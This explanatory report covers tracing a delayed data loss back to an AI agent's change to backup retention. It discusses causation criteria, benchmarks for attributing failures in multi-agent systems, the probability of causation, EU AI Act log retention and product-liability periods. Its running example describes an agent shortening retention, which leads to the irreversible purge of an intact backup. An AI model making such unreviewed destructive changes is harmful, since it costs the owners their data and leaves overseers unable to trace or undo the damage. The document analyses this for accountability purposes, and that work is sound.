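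The case against using a guardrail to predict late harm is strongest when a company treats the absence of a warning as evidence of safety. Suppose 1 in 1,000 changes will cause a late loss, and the guardrail flags half of those changes and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 changes, it catches 50 dangerous ones and raises about 5,000 false alarms. The other 50 dangerous changes get through, so an approved change has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of causing a late loss, instead of 1 in 1,000. This improvement is far too small to justify dropping other safeguards. For harms that take months to appear, companies don't have measurements of these error rates.

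Forecasts are therefore more useful for adding protection than for removing it. A warning about the retention change could trigger a test restore or a waiting period, which would do little harm if the warning were wrong. The company should not cancel a planned test because a forecast shows no risk. Repeated warnings about the same setting can also show engineers where to add a fixed rule, which would work even when the forecaster misses the danger.

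## Tracing a late failure back to an action

On day 207 the company finds that it can't restore the records and wants to know why. There are four candidate causes. A fault damaged the working copy before day 0. The agent shortened backup retention on day 0. An operator could have restored the old setting by day 6 but didn't. The backup system purged the intact copy on day 7. This example assumes that the old setting would have kept that copy past day 207. Which of the four caused the loss depends on what counts as a cause, and the usual criteria lead to different answers.

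### Four criteria

Under the first criterion, the point of no return, the cause is the step that made the failure unavoidable. In the backup example, that step is the purge, which a timer merely carried out as instructed. If the analyst can't count on the operator to intervene, the step is instead the agent's own change, because the agent's session ends on day 0 and it can't undo the change later.

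Under the *but-for* test, an event is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. All four candidates pass, because removing any one of them leaves the company with an intact copy on day 207. The request for the records passes too. If ten colleagues had permission to restore the old setting, each colleague's failure to do so also counts as a but-for cause.

The but-for test gives the wrong result when a second cause would have produced the same harm without the first. Suppose a cleanup job would have deleted the intact copy on day 90 if the copy had still existed. The company would then have lost the records even without the agent's change, so the change fails the test. The operator's inaction and the purge fail it for the same reason, even though the purge actually deleted the copy.

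Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of *actual causation* that handles such cases. It represents events as variables and uses equations to describe how each depends on the others. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, an event, or a combination of events, is an actual cause of a harm if three conditions hold:

- The event and the harm both happened.
- There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that changing the event while holding those variables at their actual values would have prevented the harm.
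- No smaller part of the event meets the second condition.

In the example, the cleanup job deleted nothing on day 90 because the copy was already gone. If we hold the job's inaction fixed and remove the agent's change, the copy survives and the company can answer the request. The change is therefore an actual cause. Scheduling the job was not an actual cause, because the purge would have deleted the copy anyway.

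The third condition matters when two causes act together. If two agents had each shortened retention on day 0, and either change alone had been enough to trigger the purge, neither change would be a but-for cause. Under Halpern's definition, the two changes together are the cause, and each is part of it.

A fourth criterion counts an event as a cause if it raised the probability of the harm. Suppose the company would originally have put the chance of undetected damage to the working copy at 1%, the chance that an agent shortens retention at 10%, the chance that nobody reverses this in time at 20%, and the chance of a request by day 207 at 50%. If these events are independent and a loss requires all of them, the probability of a loss develops like this:

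| Latest event | Probability of a loss by day 207 |
|---|---|
| none yet | 0.01% |
| a fault damages the working copy | 1% |
| the agent shortens retention | 10% |
| day 6 ends without a reversal | 50% |
| the backup system purges the intact copy | 50% |
| someone requests the records | 100% |

The purge adds nothing to the risk, because it was certain once day 6 had passed. The ranking of the other three depends on whether the increase in risk is measured as a difference or a ratio. The operator's inaction added the most percentage points (40), while the fault multiplied the risk by the largest factor (100).

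Raising the probability of harm is also different from causing it. Scheduling the cleanup job made a loss more likely, although the job never deleted anything. Conversely, an operator might move the only copy to a more reliable disk, which then fails. The move lowered the risk but was still a but-for cause of the loss.

### Why responsibility needs another rule

The criteria disagree most about the purge and about the cases with a second cause waiting:

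| Candidate | Crossed the point of no return, if the operator could act | But-for cause | But-for cause, with a cleanup job on day 90 | Actual cause, with the cleanup job | Factor by which it raised the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the working copy | no | yes | yes | yes | 100 |
| Agent's change | no | yes | no | yes | 10 |
| Operator's inaction | no | yes | no | yes | 5 |
| Purge | yes | yes | no | yes | 1 |

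Even a full list of actual causes doesn't settle who is responsible. In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed giving each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the harm depends on that cause. The two agents who shortened retention would each get 1/2. In the original example, all four candidates get the maximum of 1, because the harm already depends on each of them.

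To choose among the four, the company needs a rule based on timing, duty or knowledge. A rule that selects the earliest cause picks the fault, which may not be anyone's action. A rule based on duty picks the operator if the operator's job was to review changed settings. A rule based on what each party could have found out picks the agent if it could have run a test restore and didn't.

The right rule for tracing a failure to an action depends on why we are tracing it. Compensation requires someone to pay. An engineer who wants to prevent the next loss doesn't need to find a single culprit, and can add a test of the working copy, a block on the setting and a warning before each purge.

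### Finding the decisive error in a recorded run

Researchers have tried to automate this kind of investigation for teams of AI agents that take turns working on a task. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, combine the but-for test with a rule about timing. For a failed run τ, let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected, and let Z be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The *decisive error* is at step

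t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.

It is the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The agent acting at that step is the one responsible.

Whether correcting a mistake would have prevented the failure depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions are adjusted to be correct too. Read literally, this assumption makes every mistake decisive if the task could still have succeeded when it was made. The failure is then traced to the earliest such mistake, even if that mistake did no damage. A safer reading is to correct only one step and let the agents continue as they normally would.

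In the backup example, the record of the agent's run includes the retention change but not the earlier fault, the operator's inaction or the purge. An investigator who works only from that record will name the change as the decisive error because it is the only candidate there.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes a failure to the earliest point at which it becomes inevitable, taking the agents' roles into account. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses the error, the failure is attributed to the second agent's step. In the company's case, this rule would move the blame from the agent to an operator whose job was to review settings. Two benchmarks can therefore have different correct answers for the same failure.

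### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs of 127 agent systems. The tasks are questions that require work such as searching the web or reading files. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, one for each task, and their runs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have 5 to 130 steps.

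Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They spent about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled these by discussion.

The researchers then gave the runs to GPT-4o in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for finding the responsible agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step was best for finding the step where the mistake happened, with an average accuracy of 14.2%. On the short runs, reading the whole log found the right step less often than choosing one at random, which would be right 19% of the time.

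Accuracy fell as the logs grew longer, and in runs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the exact step. They were more useful for narrowing the search. On the hand-designed system's runs, reading the whole log located the error to within five steps in 43% of cases. All three methods also correctly identified which of that system's agents made decisive errors most often, so a developer could learn where to improve the system without a reliable diagnosis of any single run.

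### Methods and scores in 2026

Later methods are meant to separate the original mistake from its consequences. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIEF, which first turns the log into a graph of subtasks, agents and the data they pass to each other. A language model writes criteria for the success of each subtask. The method then works backwards through the failed subtasks, down to individual steps, and checks whether each suspicious step went wrong by itself or received bad input. It excludes mistakes that the agents later corrected.

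*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that starts from the step where the failure became visible. It traces the flow of information back from there and marks where an error entered, spread or disappeared. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat an action without making progress. The two searches produce up to four candidates, and EMFA uses a language model to judge which repair would have saved the run. Removing the loop search lowered accuracy on the short runs from 50% to 33%.

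These are the results on Who&When, in percent. "Long" means the runs of the hand-designed system and "short" means those of the algorithm-generated systems.

| Method | Has the task's correct answer | Agent, long | Step, long | Agent, short | Step, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | no | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Step by step (2025) | no | 32.8 | 8.8 | 26.0 | 15.3 |
| CHIEF | no | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
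| EMFA | no | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| CHIEF | yes | 77.6 | 29.3 | 76.8 | 52.0 |
| FAMAS | yes | 62.1 | 41.4 | 55.6 | 23.8 |

EMFA's lead over CHIEF on the long runs is two runs out of 58. EMFA used GPT-4o and CHIEF used DeepSeek-V3.2, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than both of these models and might score higher.

FAMAS reruns the failed task many times and looks for steps that are statistically associated with failure. It has the best step accuracy on the long runs but uses about eight times as many tokens on them as CHIEF. On the short runs it does much worse than CHIEF.

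### What the labels measure

A score on Who&When measures agreement with three experts. Nobody corrected the labelled steps and reran the systems to see whether they would succeed. EMFA's final check is also a language model's judgement about a repair. Liao and colleagues chose this check to match the way the experts worked.

Some of the logs don't contain enough evidence for a firm answer, because they record what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that a developer couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures from such logs. They therefore built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures with full records and systems that researchers can rerun. In their tests, an agent that could search the full record found the right step in 30% of cases, compared with 17% when they withheld the inputs and the description of the system. When the agent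 could also rerun the system from suspicious steps, it found the right step in 33% of cases. Their labels also come from experts, who at first agreed only moderately well on the right step.

*CatchBench* (2026) notes that a run may contain poor steps besides the one marked as decisive, so a single label can miss other mistakes. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several failure-inducing steps per run, which suits the backup example better because four events were each necessary for the loss.

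Researchers can get labels with a causal basis by creating the failures themselves. To build Who&When Pro, researchers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause.

But inserted errors can be too easy to recognise. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of these runs by an agent that plays text games. A simple classifier that read each step separately found the inserted error in every run, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found it in 59%. The classifier never compared one step with another, so it can't have traced how an error led to the failure.

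In the same runs, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error. Xu and Gao trained four models on the labels, and all scored at least 99.7%. When they added plausible reasoning after the error, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, although the error hadn't moved. On a different benchmark with both inserted and natural errors, a word-based classifier beat GPT-4.1 on the inserted ones (66% to 48%) but lost on the natural ones (20% to 55%).

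Rerunning a natural failure avoids this problem, but agents don't behave the same way every time. Suppose a system succeeds in 30% of reruns from a certain step, and in 80% after someone corrects that step. One successful rerun after the correction proves little, since the system might have succeeded without it. Many reruns can show that the mistake raised the probability of failure from 20% to 70%, but not whether the original run would have succeeded with the step corrected.

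### When nobody can run the past again

The runs in these benchmarks last minutes or hours, and each record ends with the failure. A late harm usually appears after the record has ended. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* that researchers can't go back and retry a step after an irreversible action, such as deleting a file. After 207 days, the people, software and other data have also changed.

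To replay the backup example exactly, the company would need a complete copy of its systems from day 0. That copy would include the intact backup, so the company could restore the records from it. An exact replay is therefore possible only if the loss isn't final.

A partial replay is still useful. As with a forecast, the company can test the purge on a copy of its current system. This confirms that the change could have caused the loss. To show that it did, an investigator needs at least three records from the time:

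- the log entry for the setting change, including the old value and who made the change
- the list of copies deleted on day 7
- evidence that one of those copies was intact, such as a successful test restore or a checksum that matches a known good version

The last item is the hardest to obtain afterwards, because the purge deleted the copy an investigator would examine. If that copy was already damaged, the agent's change made no difference to the outcome.

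### The probability of causation

When investigators can't reconstruct an individual case, they can compare groups. Epidemiologists do this for diseases that appear years after an exposure. The *relative risk*, RR, is the risk among those exposed divided by the risk among those not exposed. Under certain assumptions, the probability that the exposure caused the harm in a randomly chosen exposed case is

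(RR − 1) / RR.

Suppose a provider follows 10,000 archives whose retention period an agent shortened and 10,000 similar ones that no agent touched. In the first group 120 companies lose records, compared with 100 in the second, so the relative risk is 1.2. If the first group would also have had 100 losses without the agent, the change caused 20 of its 120 losses, or about 17%.

| Relative risk | Probability of causation |
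|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 10 | 90% |

The probability exceeds one half only when the relative risk is above 2. In many countries, civil claimants have to show that their explanation is more likely than not. At a relative risk of 1.2, none of the 120 companies could show this from the statistics alone, although the agent caused about 20 of the losses. If each company instead received 17% of its loss, the total would roughly equal the harm the agent caused, but most of the money would go to companies it hadn't harmed.

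The formula assumes that the two groups would have had the same risk without the exposure. Companies that ask an agent to cut storage costs may already keep fewer spare copies, which would explain part of the difference in risk.

It also assumes that the exposure never prevents the harm. Suppose the agent's changes prevent 20 of the 100 losses that would have happened without them and cause 40 new ones. The total is still 120 and the relative risk is still 1.2, but the changes caused a third of the losses rather than a sixth.

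Comparing total losses can completely hide an effect on their timing. If the agent's changes bring losses forward from the third year to the first, both groups have the same number of losses after four years, and the relative risk is 1. Incomplete follow-up also distorts the comparison if it differs between the groups.

The sample also has to be large. With 120 losses in one group of 10,000 archives and 100 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from about 0.92 to 1.56, so the data are compatible with no effect. At the same rates, the provider would need roughly 21,000 archives in each group for the interval to exclude 1.

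Even a precise result is an average over the group. The 17% may come from 20 losses that the agent certainly caused and 100 that it had nothing to do with. Evidence about the individual case is therefore far more useful than the average, and a company that has a matching checksum and a deletion list from day 7 doesn't need the formula.

### Log retention under the EU's AI Act

Whether such evidence still exists depends partly on how long the law requires companies to keep it. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum for *high-risk* systems, which include AI used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and some AI in products covered by safety law. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider of such a system and the organisation using it must each keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose warrants it. Other law, particularly on data protection,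 can override these periods.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 without changing the articles on log retention. The obligations for the listed high-risk uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by safety law from 2 August 2028.

If the six months run from the day of the event, a company that keeps only the minimum may delete the log entry for day 0 around day 183, 24 days before the request. An agent that manages ordinary company backups probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway, so the minimum wouldn't apply to it.

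The act also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. The documentation describes how the provider designed and tested the system, but not what the system did on a particular day.

### Liability periods and presumptions

Claims for compensation can arrive long after the log-retention period ends. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, and it counts software as a product. It covers products that come onto the market or into service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones.

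The new directive would not help the company in the backup example. Only natural persons can claim, and loss of data counts only if nobody uses the data for professional purposes. Suppose instead that the lost records are someone's family photographs, and that a defect in the agent led to the deletion. These are the periods that matter:

| Rule | Period | Starts | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
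| Minimum log retention for high-risk AI | 6 months | presumably when the system records the event | the entry for day 0 may be gone by about day 183 |
| Time limit for starting a claim | 3 years | when the person knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable | probably starts on day 207 or later |
| Expiry of the right to compensation | 10 years | when the product comes onto the market | could end before day 207 if the product is old |
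| Expiry for latent personal injury | 25 years | when the product comes onto the market | doesn't apply to lost photographs |

The three-year limit allows for a long onset delay, because it starts only when the injured person could have known enough to make a claim. If it starts on day 207, the owner of the photographs has until about day 1,302. A company that keeps logs for only the six-month minimum could have deleted the relevant log more than three years before that.

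The ten-year period, however, can end before the owner discovers the loss. This happens if the software came onto the market nine years and eight months before day 0, because the right to compensation then expires around day 120. A substantial modification of the product starts a new ten-year period.

The 25-year period applies when someone couldn't start proceedings within ten years because a personal injury took so long to appear. An example would be eye damage after many years of high blood glucose from a defective insulin controller. Six months of logs would cover a small fraction of that exposure.

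The directive uses presumptions to make up for some of the missing evidence. A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume the link if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. For example, a deleted photograph would be consistent with a defect that makes an agent delete backups.

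The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity, or a similar obstacle, makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are at least likely. A 17% probability of causation would probably not be enough. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though not that the defect caused the damage. The duty covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so the parties could dispute whether it applies to logs that a company deleted before the claim. The law firm Matheson, in *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), advises life sciences businesses to review how long they keep safety and decision records.

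Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability also isn't reduced when a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage. It can be reduced or eliminated if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was at fault. If an outside operator failed to restore the retention setting, the manufacturer of a defective agent would still owe the owner of the photographs full compensation. If the owner ignored a clear warning for six days, the court could reduce the amount. The conduct of all three is a but-for cause of the loss, but the law treats them differently because of their relationship to the claimant.

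Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. By June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had done so, and ten other countries had published drafts. Matheson reported on 4 December that Ireland still hadn't published a draft.

The company that lost its business records has to rely on its contracts and on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

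A company can keep evidence for longer than the legal minimum if data protection law allows. In the backup example, the log entry for the setting change, the deletion list and the checksums would take up very little space. If the company expects requests for old records up to two years after a change, and wants to cover a three-year period for claims after that, it should keep these items for at least five years. It also has to store them where the agent's new retention setting doesn't apply.
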